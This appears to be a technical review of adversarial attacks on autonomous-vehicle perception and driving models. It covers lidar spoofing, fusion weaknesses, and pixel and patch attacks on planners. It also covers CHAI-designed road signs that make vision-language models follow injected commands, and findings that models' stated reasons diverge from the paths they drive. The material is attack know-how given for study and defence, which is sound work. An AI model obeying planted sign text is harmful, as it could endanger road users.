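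Stripes are the clearest example here of a weakness within the training conditions. A vehicle can misjudge the distance to a striped fence or railing even without an adversary, which is why Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida work, calls it a safety problem. More pictures of fences won't help when nothing in the two images distinguishes one stripe from the next. The team therefore changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

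### False echoes and false positions

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as c·t/2, where t is the time its laser pulse takes to return and c is the speed of light. If laser light from another source arrives at the right moment, the sensor may mistake it for an echo and record a point where there is nothing. False light can also drown out real echoes and hide an object from the sensor. In the first security study of lidar-based perception, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to make false obstacles appear close in front of a vehicle.

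The attacks have since grown much stronger. According to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025), early ones could add a few hundred points, while the best recent ones can falsify 99% of the points across a sector of about 83 degrees. An attacker may not need that many. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which a few well-chosen points make a learned detector report an object, because the detector responds to patterns in the points without checking that a whole car is there. Such a cluster lies outside the training conditions, even if the detector's output looks normal.

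Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature to reject light from other sources. Mirrors should defeat this defence because they return the lidar's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes one mirror that hides a traffic cone by deflecting pulses away from it, so that a damaged stretch of road looks clear, and another that creates a phantom obstacle. Both errors occur because the software calculates positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line. The training data will include some reflections, since shop windows can cause similar errors, but it probably won't include a mirror angled to hide a cone.

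Lidar also tells many vehicles where they are. The software slides and turns the latest scan until it fits a map, or earlier scans, as closely as possible:

T* = argmin_T Σ e(T·pᵢ)²

The pᵢ are the measured points, T is a candidate position and heading, and e is the distance from each point, once moved by T, to the nearest matching feature. On a straight road beside a long wall, the wall determines the car's sideways position well. But sliding the scan forwards along the wall hardly changes the sum, so the estimate of how far along the road the car is depends on a few objects, such as a signpost and the corner of a building. If an attacker erases those objects or adds a false wall, the best fit may be metres from the car's true position.

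Nagata and colleagues rated places along a route by how much of this important information came from one direction. Streets with buildings on all sides held up well against attacks because the untouched part of the scan was enough to correct the rest. Open areas were more vulnerable, since their few useful features tended to lie close together. In simulation, attacks at locations chosen with their method caused position errors 12 to 15 times as large as attacks at random locations. An operator can use the same rating to find vulnerable stretches of its own routes.

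They then attacked a real ground vehicle running three common localisation algorithms in turn:

| Algorithm | Position error when the attack erased points | Position error when it added points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

A car touches the lane marking after drifting only about 0.3 metres on a local road or 0.7 metres on a motorway. In simulation, adding points was generally the stronger of the two attacks, but the real equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers, so a tester who relied on the simulator would have ranked the attacks wrongly.

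The main caveat is that Nagata and colleagues assumed the vehicle located itself by lidar alone, without satellite positioning or motion sensors. They suggest adding motion sensors as a defence. The algorithms also match shapes by geometry, so the weakness doesn't come from a gap in training data. Losing a quarter of the scan in an open square can disrupt localisation even if the driving software was trained on many similar places.

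Even a small position error can cause errors elsewhere in the driving software. Zhang and colleagues shifted a vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded data from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In one case, the prediction software then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the first, although the detector and tracker were working correctly.

Other sensors can also be fooled, though each presents its own obstacles for the attacker. False radar signals can create or hide objects, but they weaken with distance. Forged satellite signals can gradually shift a position estimate, usually to within metres at best. Sound can shake a motion sensor and make it register false movement, but the source must be close and well aimed. Thermal cameras, which some vehicles use to find people in the dark, can mistake other heat sources for obstacles, as heise online's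 *Study* reports.

### What an error has to survive

Zhang and colleagues use a System Error Propagation Graph to trace how an attack that produces a false reading can affect the vehicle. The graph starts from the attack, follows the errors it causes inside the software, and ends in a physical result such as a collision or hard braking. Each arrow between these steps has a condition that the error must meet to spread further. The most important conditions are the error's precision, duration and distance from the vehicle.

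Attacks that cause only brief errors often fail because of the tracker, the software that links detections from one frame to the next. Suppose a tracker accepts a new object after three detections in five frames and drops an old one after five misses in a row. An attack with a 70% chance of success in each frame, independent of the other frames, has an 84% chance of getting a false object accepted within five given frames, but only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting a real object dropped over the same frames. A detector that misses an object in 70% of frames may therefore have little effect on the vehicle.

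A planner doesn't brake hard for something far away. Zhang and colleagues' main example is a lidar attack that causes the system to detect a vehicle that isn't there, and their graph shows two ways this could cause hard braking.

A direct attack on lidar is to make a false car appear just ahead, so that the detector registers an obstacle in the vehicle's path and the vehicle brakes. The attacker has to imitate the dense cloud of points that a real car that close would return over a wide angle. Faking objects less than five metres away remains difficult against modern lidars and good detectors.

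The other way is to fake a moving car farther away. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and the false car appears 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, drifting towards the lane at 1 metre per second. The tracker records the false car's positions and works out its speed. The predictor extends that movement and calculates that both cars will be in the same place in three seconds. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision, even though the attacker didn't have to place any false points near the vehicle. The false car has to move believably over many frames, but Zhang and colleagues judge that existing equipment can do this, which makes the indirect method more practical.

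Tracking and prediction can therefore filter out an error or enlarge it. In another experiment on the nuScenes data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history after half a second. With so little history for the new object, the predictor made no forecast for it. The detector detected the car throughout, and changing a label takes less precision than hiding a car.

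Details of the driving software can also block an attack that seems workable in theory. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, uses its learned predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo makes no prediction for a parked car, which would defeat a published attack that uses small errors in a parked car's position to create a large false movement.

The graph organises expert judgement and doesn't calculate probabilities. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated each aspect of correctness as correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The method assumes separate modules, so it doesn't cover end-to-end driving models. For a modular vehicle, a tester can use the graph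 to find the arrow where an attack is most likely to fail and test that step first.

### When one sensor decides

Makers often answer worries about these attacks by pointing out that their vehicles have several kinds of sensor. This is a good argument, because if someone erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. If attacks on the camera and the lidar each worked one time in ten, independently, both would work together only one time in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system that combined sensors, so many published success rates are probably too high for vehicles that combine them.

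But when a vehicle combines sensors, a false reading from a precise sensor can outweigh a correct one from a less precise sensor. A common method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose the lidar's distance estimates are good to 0.1 metres and the camera's to 1 metre. The lidar then gets 100 times the weight. If a false lidar reading puts a car at 20 metres while the camera correctly puts it at 30, the combined estimate is (100 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 101, or about 20.1 metres.

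A careful system would first detect that the two readings differ by ten times the camera's usual error, and would then have to choose which one to use. An attacker can also avoid detection by shifting the car only 1.5 metres, which is well within the camera's own possible error.

Zhang and colleagues mark this condition on their graphs with notes such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". Which sensor dominates depends on what the vehicle is trying to find out:

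| What the vehicle needs to know | Sensor that may settle it | Why the others may not correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a traffic light, wording of a sign | Camera | Lidar and radar can't read them |
| Exact distance to a car | Lidar | One camera measures direction much better than distance |
| Its own position | Satellite receiver, or lidar matched to a map | The other sources are uncertain at that moment or missing |
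| Whether something is ahead in thick fog | Radar | Fog weakens both cameras and lidar |

One sensor's input can also dominate only briefly. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues review, the adversary waits until the vehicle's other position estimates are uncertain, when satellite signals have the most influence, and then sends false ones.

Researchers at Duke University found a way to create false lidar readings that match the camera image. A single image shows a car's direction, but a smaller car nearby and a larger one farther away can look the same. The car's possible positions fill a widening pyramid, or frustum, in front of the camera, and false lidar points anywhere inside it match the image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this frustum attack worked on six perception designs, including three ways of combining camera and lidar, and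 got past three defences built to catch false lidar points. An earlier Duke article, *WARNING* (2022), suggests adding 3D cameras or sharing data with nearby cars. A stereo camera would help because it measures distance without lidar. Striped patterns can mislead it too, but the attacker would have to make the false stereo and lidar distances match.

Attacks on several sensors at once also undermine the one-in-a-hundred calculation, because the attacks on each sensor are not independent. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that coordinates false camera and lidar inputs to create the same phantom object. A single object may also mislead every sensor. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a study in which two small objects continuously hid a car from the lidar, camera and radar of a real test vehicle.

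Combined sensors are also vulnerable to delay. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a detector that combined it with current camera images missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. Domeke and colleagues warn that a system may also keep relying on a corrupted camera as usual if the images still arrive in the right format and nothing signals a fault.

A maker's list of sensors is weak evidence on its own. A tester should ask which sensor's data determines the answer to each important question and what the vehicle does when two sensors give conflicting data. The tester should then repeat the attack with the other sensors as degraded as the operational design domain allows, for example by attacking the camera in heavy rain that weakens the lidar.

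The rule a vehicle follows when its sensors disagree affects which attacks are easier. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool every sensor to hide an object but only one to fake an obstacle. If it brakes only when two sensors agree, faking an obstacle is harder, but in a vehicle with two sensors the attacker can hide a real object by fooling either one. Braking when any sensor detects an obstacle suits a robotaxi better than a military supply vehicle, because an enemy able to fool the supply vehicle's lidar could choose where it stops.

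## Driving models that go from image to action or read text

A rule such as "brake if any sensor detects an obstacle" needs software that keeps a list of obstacles, and an end-to-end driving model may not have one. If the car drives at a cyclist, a tester can't look up whether a detector missed the cyclist or a planner failed to account for them. The tester has only the camera images, the chosen path and a very large set of unlabelled numbers computed in between. Testers often can't tell what caused the failure, so it's hard to predict which other scenes will produce it.

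Some of these models produce intermediate results that a person can read, such as scores for different paths or a written explanation. Researchers have attacked both kinds, mostly in simulators or on recorded images. They tested research models and general-purpose AI models, not production cars.

### Planners that score possible paths

One common design starts with a fixed set of candidate paths, sometimes thousands. The network gives each path v a score ℓ_v based on the camera images, and the car follows the path with the highest score. Suppose slowing down behind a lorry scores 5.1 and continuing at full speed scores 4.9. An attacker who shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.2 switches the plan from slowing down to continuing at full speed, rather than making the car brake a little less.

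Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, built an attack called DERAIL on this weakness. It is a white-box attack that looks for the most harmful pixel changes. But picking the highest score is an abrupt step, and a tiny change in one pixel usually has no effect on the result. While designing the attack, the researchers therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average of all the paths:

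τ̂ = Σ_v softmax(β·ℓ_v) · τ_v

Here τ_v is a candidate path, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring path. This average changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can calculate which pixel changes would push it forwards, sideways or into sudden braking. In the tests, the planners chose paths as they normally do.

The researchers compared two ways of changing the picture. The digital attack altered every pixel of the front camera's image by at most 3% of the full brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. The patch attack pasted a conspicuous pattern onto a nearby vehicle in the image. They never printed the patches. These are the collision rates for four planners:

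| Planner | Digital test: no attack | Digital test: attack | Patch test: no attack | Patch test: random pattern | Patch test: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The results for GTRS-DP show why a tester needs both the patch and the digital attack. The patch raised its collision rate by little more than one percentage point, the smallest increase of the four, but under the digital attack it crashed in half the scenes.

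The digital attack has two advantages: it covers the whole image, and the attacker can recalculate it for every frame. To separate their effects, Bouzidi and colleagues also tried applying the same whole-image change to every frame. With this fixed change, DiffusionDrive crashed in 34.7% of scenes, compared with 44.3% when the change was recalculated for each frame, and GTRS-DP crashed in 44.7%, compared with 54.1%. For those two planners, covering the whole image probably matters more than recalculating. Recalculating made a larger difference for GTRS-Dense, which crashed in 15.2% of scenes with the fixed change and 37.3% with recalculation.

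The two attacks also suit different adversaries. A patch only needs a surface the camera can see. To change every pixel, the attacker has to alter the images before they reach the network. Most pranksters couldn't do this, but an army that had broken into the vehicle's software could. An attacker with that much access might find it simpler to falsify the path directly, although small pixel changes would be harder to discover afterwards.

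The collision rates are more informative than the paper's headline success rate of 100% for the digital attack. Any drop in a planner's driving score, however small, counts as a success, and random patterns also succeeded in 42–55% of scenes. Even the collision rates may overstate the danger, because the planner can't correct a bad choice. The benchmark, NAVSIM, has the planner choose a path from recorded images, then simulates the car following it without giving the planner new images along the way.

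Whether GTRS-Dense appeared safe depended on the attack used to test it. Three more general attacks, designed to increase the model's training error or distort its internal features, left its collision rate between 5.7% and 8.0%, no worse than with no attack. DERAIL, designed specifically to cause dangerous driving, more than tripled the rate. A maker's report that its planner withstood "adversarial attacks" therefore means little unless it also explains what the attacks were designed to do.

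GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense have extra learned scores that predict whether each path will cause a collision or leave the road. But these scores come from the same image features that the attack corrupts, so they can be wrong at the same time as the rest of the model's output. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a geometry-based check between scoring and driving. The check would need obstacle positions from a separate source, such as lidar, to avoid relying on the same corrupted features.

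DERAIL barely transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which use different image networks and picture sizes. It transferred somewhat within the GTRS family. For example, a change designed on GTRS-Dense raised GTRS-DP's collision rate from 5.1% to 11.4%. A maker that builds on a public image network may therefore make the attacker's work easier.

### Signs that the model follows as instructions

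A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text. In a driving system, the software might ask it what is ahead and what the car should do, then convert the answer into movement. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the calculation as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

The network f_v turns the image I into numbers, f_t does the same for the operator's written instructions p, and the language model f_l combines both sets of numbers into an answer y. Words on a sign are part of the image, so f_v encodes them too, but its output doesn't record whether a highway authority or a prankster put the sign there.

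A car has to obey some signs, so it can't solve this by ignoring all writing. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the words "turn right", which might direct a car around a roadblock, point to a car park it doesn't need or lead it off a cliff. The words are the same each time, so the model has to judge from the surroundings whether to follow them.

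CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for designing signs that a model will wrongly follow. It is a black-box attack, but the attacker has to be able to send the model test pictures and must know the operator's instructions. In the first stage, a second language model suggests short phrases, learns which of them worked and suggests more. The second stage searches for the best combination of phrase and colours:

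maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = y* ]

Here π is the wording and appearance of the sign, g adds the sign to picture Iᵢ, and y* is the command the attacker wants. The term in brackets is 1 if the model f gives that command and 0 otherwise. Using several pictures makes the sign less dependent on one exact view, as optimising a pattern for many viewing angles does. In a drone-landing task, signs designed for a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% on new ones. Signs designed for several pictures worked 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% on new ones.

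The main driving test used DriveLM, a system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about images from six cameras. Burbano and colleagues ran it on still images of streets with two off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. The signs made GPT-4o output the attacker's command in 81.8% of cases. On pictures the attacker hadn't used to design the signs, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. The equivalent rates for InternVL2.5 were 51.3% with a sign and 33.1% without, so a large part of its apparent vulnerability was a tendency to give wrong answers even when there was no sign.

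The researchers also printed signs and put them in front of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go in 4.3% of cases. That rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. These rates come from photographs taken with the robot's camera, so they measure commands, not crashes.

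In perhaps the most worrying result, GPT-4o's explanation correctly described the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. Better obstacle detection wouldn't have helped, because the model had already found the obstacle.

Wording mattered more than colour. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and the full method worked 73% of the time. The order was the same on DriveLM, at 58%, 66% and 84%, but the gap between wording and colour was much smaller. Colour can still decide individual cases, as in one street scene where the same one-word sign failed in one set of colours and worked in another.

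The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, although Burbano and colleagues show only individual examples. A sign in a language that few people nearby can read might stay up longer before anyone reports it. Tests should therefore include signs in languages that the vehicle's instructions don't use.

GPT-4o was much less susceptible when Chang and colleagues added small lines of text to pictures in an image-editing task, following plain misleading instructions only about 8% of the time. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In the editing task, a user had already told the model exactly what to do, and the added text had to override that. DriveLM's questions about what the car should do are open-ended, so a sign can supply the answer. The wording of the CHAI signs had also been chosen through a search for effective phrasing. *Reading Between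 the Pixels* (2026) likewise notes that vulnerability to written instructions in images varies substantially between models.

### Patterns that make the model misdescribe the road

An attacker can also mislead a vision-language model without using words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patterned patches on three such driving models in the CARLA simulator. Dolphins writes a free-form description of the scene, OmniDrive adds 3D positions to its text, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects, then chooses an action.

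In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel was meant to make the model advise accelerating. In the other, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model advise turning right, into a concrete barrier. The attack was black-box and took about 6,000 queries per patch, so limiting how often outsiders can query a model might slow an attacker.

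| Model | Unsafe advice at crossing | Unsafe advice on motorway | Unsafe advice without a patch | Mentions pedestrian, no patch | Mentions pedestrian, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

With the patch, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of video frames and advised accelerating in 68.4%. These shares total 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. As with GPT-4o and the robot, detecting the hazard didn't guarantee a safe decision.

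The unsafe advice also persisted, with the longest unbroken run averaging between 6.2 and 7.8 frames at two frames a second. A car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in three seconds, and a rule that waits for three to five frames to agree would have accepted the bad advice. The motorway durations are only approximate. The billboard became visible at about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for about seven frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12 per run.

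A model's overall attack success rate can understate its vulnerability during the most dangerous part of the approach. OmniDrive had the lowest overall rate of the three models on the motorway and the middle one at the crossing, but it was the most vulnerable between 10 and 25 metres from the patch, where a car has to commit to braking or steering. At the crossing, its rate in that range was 82–91%. Testers should report results by distance as well as overall.

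Fernandez and colleagues describe their tests as closed-loop, but they report the models' advice and not how many cars hit anything. They simulated the patches rather than printing them. It is unclear whether they designed separate patches for each model, since they mention querying only Dolphins in the search. If they reused the Dolphins patches on the other two models, those results show strong transfer, and keeping a model secret would do less to protect it.

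Burbano and colleagues found patterned patches much weaker than Fernandez and colleagues did, which is another reason for caution. In their drone-landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image made a different model choose the wrong roof only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time. The tasks also differ, and Fernandez and colleagues used only two staged scenes, so their patches had to work under less varied conditions.

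### Reasons that don't match the driving

A model that outputs a reason for its driving seems to restore some of what testers lose when a single network replaces separate modules. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for instance, output a path and a short reason, such as slowing down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. If the path followed from the reason, a tester could check the reason.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested this link by corrupting the text that Alpamayo receives with its camera images. They misspelled words, changed capitals and scrambled letters without changing the intended meaning. The attack alters this text rather than road signs, so a person at the roadside would need access to the text to carry it out. Similar errors could also arise without an attacker if a car's speech recognition mishears a passenger.

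In the first test, on 195 recorded scenes, the attacker could try up to 100 corrupted versions of the text and needed only one to work. The attack substantially changed the stated reasoning in 84% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 42% for Alpamayo 1.5, which had extra reinforcement learning. It increased the average path error by more than a metre in 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5.

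The second test was closed-loop, with 50 simulated drives and a single random corruption at each step. The attack pushed the car off course in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. These rates are higher than in the first test even though the attacker couldn't pick the best corruption. The two tests define success differently, and small errors had time to build up in the second.

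Vehicles that went off course usually didn't crash. Under attack, Alpamayo 1 went off course in 36 of 50 drives (72%), but the attack added only three or four collisions. The simulator's results also vary from run to run. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the error of a clean drive from that of each corrupted one, but this doesn't show how much two clean drives would differ. A tester repeating the experiment should run each clean drive several times to measure that variation.

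The link between reasons and paths was weak. Either one sometimes changed while the other stayed much the same, and some of these path changes were large. A sensible written reason is therefore poor evidence that the car is about to act sensibly, and a runtime monitor that checks only the reasons would miss some dangerous paths.

Correctly spelled malicious instructions disrupted Alpamayo 1 much less than misspellings did. They mostly had no effect, and the model's average path error was 0.84–0.88 metres, slightly less than the 0.93 metres with a neutral instruction. A simple program that tidied the text before the model received it roughly halved the success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning, from 84% to 43%, and added almost no delay. The program wouldn't help against a correctly spelled sign in the camera image.

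### Does broad pretraining help or hurt?

Vision-language models learn from a huge general collection of images and text before learning to drive. Supporters argue that this pretraining makes rare scenes less unfamiliar to the model. A driving dataset may contain no sofas in the fast lane, but a general collection will contain many pictures of sofas, and text explaining that they are heavy and don't move by themselves. A model that connects these facts might slow down for an object that never appears in its driving data. Pretraining in effect widens the training conditions, but makes them much harder to list.

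This argument is plausible, and Burbano and colleagues make it when they present common-sense reasoning as a promising way to handle situations with little or no training data. But neither they nor the other attack studies measure the benefit. Fernandez and colleagues found that their three models mentioned a pedestrian in about 90–95% of frames without a patch, but a pedestrian on a crossing is an ordinary scene. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to train the same driving model with and without broad pretraining and compare the two on rare scenes.

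The evidence for the harm is more direct, because CHAI depends on the model's ability to read. A network trained only to detect cars and lane markings might treat a sign saying "proceed" as an unknown object, but it couldn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable than InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading, though two models are a weak basis for a general rule. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-5 read text in pictures well but mostly didn't use it in its plans, even when the text was a useful warning.

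These results don't show how a carefully trained driving model would respond to a false sign. Burbano and colleagues didn't test models adapted to driving. Alpamayo's resistance to malicious typed text suggests that such models may be harder to command, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues didn't put the same words on signs.

Preventing the model from reading text would block the CHAI attack, but would also remove much of the benefit of reading. For example, a road worker may hold up a handwritten sign because a normal one isn't available. Checking who issued an instruction works in a household with a few known users, as Burbano and colleagues point out, but not on a public street.

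A more promising approach is to separate reading instructions from deciding whether to follow them. Chang and colleagues had one AI agent list the instructions in a picture, a second judge which to follow, and a third make the plan. With this setup, GPT-5 followed 97% of useful warnings, up from 4%, and no misleading instructions. Five of the other six models followed at least 90% of the useful warnings and at most 3.3% of the misleading instructions. The sixth, DeepSeek, followed only 38% of the useful warnings. These tests didn't involve driving, and the extra steps would add delay in a vehicle.

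Testers should put the words "turn right" on a sign beside a real roadblock in one scene and on a poster beside a clear road in another. A car that ignores all writing will fail the first test and pass the second, and a car that follows all writing will do the opposite.

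## Errors that build up while driving, and hostile road users

Control is more vulnerable to errors than recognition because each action changes the next input. A classifier that mislabels one photograph of a sign does not affect the next photograph, but a car that wrongly obeys a "turn right" sign ends up on a different road, and every later decision starts from there. One small error can therefore lead to more, and an adversary may only need to cause the first.

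### How one mistake leads to the next

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly errors can build up in a policy that copies an expert. The analysis assumes that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step in situations the expert also met. A drive lasts T steps, and each step is scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible).

If a mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected extra cost would be at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), that limit is 0.1.

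In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never went, and the policy gets every remaining step wrong. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the car is where the expert would be, so its error rate is still ε per step.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε, or 0.1.
3. That mistake can spoil at most the whole drive, at a cost of T, or 100.

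Multiplying the chance by the cost gives T²ε = 0.1 × 100 = 10, a hundred times the figure without compounding. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, π the policy and π* the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because a first mistake at step 60 can spoil only the last 41 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accounts for this by giving a first mistake at step t a probability of ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and counting T − t + 1 spoiled steps. Multiplying the two and summing over a 100-step drive gives an average of about 4.9 spoiled steps, still nearly 50 times the number without compounding. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the T²ε bound from 10 to 40. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, which is every step in the drive, so it is no use for longer drives.

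A real car can usually recover from one poor steering decision, so its extra cost will typically be well below the bound. How far below depends on how well the policy recovers.

Steering is in one respect harder than this calculation assumes. The calculation counts each action as right or wrong, but a steering angle is a continuous number, and no policy matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors in such problems can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system would settle down by itself after a disturbance. For example, an error that grew by 5% per step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

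Their proof for these self-settling systems covers policies whose output varies smoothly with the input and involves at most a fixed amount of randomness. In their simulations, errors grew less with diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, and even less when the policy chose several actions at once and carried them out before looking again. Sufficiently varied expert recordings also limit the growth. But choosing several actions at once is riskier if someone nearby is hostile, because the car can't react until it finishes the sequence. At ten actions a second, a sequence of eight takes 0.8 seconds.

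### Training on the policy's own mistakes

More recordings of good driving may not teach a policy to recover from mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When the policy learned only from a person's laps, extra laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were so similar that they contained little about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the same kind of training left Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them and the data had no examples of getting unstuck.

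Their solution was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

With one lap of driving per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

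DAgger aims for a low error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. If ε now stands for that rate, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3, instead of 10. If even an expert couldn't recover from a mistake, u could be as large as T, and the bound would again be T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in every problem, even if it can keep consulting the expert. DAgger therefore helps most where mistakes are recoverable.

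An adversary can attack both ε and u. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as making a policy robust across the states it encounters, but those are the states it reached during training, and ε is an average over them. Suppose the car drifted up to half a metre off-centre in training and the expert corrected it each time. Another driver could crowd it onto the shoulder at an angle that never came up. That driver could also do this beside a concrete barrier, where even an expert may be unable to recover, instead of beside a wide verge, where recovery is easy and u is small.

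Developers could include crowding in the training rounds, but only if they thought of it or had a way of finding it. A tester should therefore ask which recoveries the policy was trained on, then start test drives from positions and angles beyond those covered in training.

### Changing what the policy observes

A policy trained by reinforcement learning practises on its own mistakes from the start, because it learns by trial and error. It can still fail if an adversary changes what it observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines the problem as follows. The world is in a true state s, and the adversary replaces the policy's observation of it with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s):

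a ~ π(· | ν(s)), with ν(s) in B(s)
s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

The policy π chooses its action a using the false observation, but the next state s′ depends on the true state. If a car is 12 metres ahead but the policy observes 15, the policy will drive as if it had 15 metres, and the real gap will shrink from 12.

The set B(s) usually contains states close to the true one, such as those within a sensor's normal error. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a speed-limit sign. The adversary is allowed to change the number, which the policy might not be able to detect, but not to turn the sign into a stop sign, which a simple check could catch. A claim that a policy is robust to altered observations means little unless it specifies B(s), because the policy might cope with distance errors of one metre and fail at two.

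An attacker has an important advantage if the driving policy stays fixed once it is in use. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) points out that attacking a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the driving policy's reward. An attacker who knows the policy and can simulate the road can therefore use standard training methods to find a nearly optimal attack.

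### A few changes at the right moment

A car approaching a junction at 10 metres per second that can brake at 7.6 m/s² needs v²/(2a), or about 6.6 metres, to stop. One false reading 50 metres from the junction may make it speed up briefly, but it can slow down again after the next correct reading. If the car gets the same false reading 7 metres from the path of an oncoming car, it may keep going, and a tenth of a second later it will be too close to stop.

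Constant false readings can make an attack fail. They might slow the targeted car so early that it reaches the junction after the oncoming car has passed. They also give a runtime monitor more chances to detect the attack.

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, trained an adversary to choose its moments. In simplified form, its task was to

maximise the chance of causing a collision, with s′ₜ = sₜ + xₜ·δₜ, |δₜ| ≤ m and Σ xₜ ≤ K

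In this formula, s′ₜ is the altered observation at step t, xₜ is 1 if the adversary makes a change at that step and 0 if it doesn't, δₜ is the change, m is the largest change allowed, and K is the number of changes allowed per drive.

The adversary attacked driving policies trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policies controlled only acceleration and braking, and their input was a short list of numbers describing the car's own motion and the six nearest vehicles. Each drive lasted at most 30 steps and involved either a left turn across traffic at a junction without lights or a merge from a slip road. In the main comparison, the adversary could change four observations per drive.

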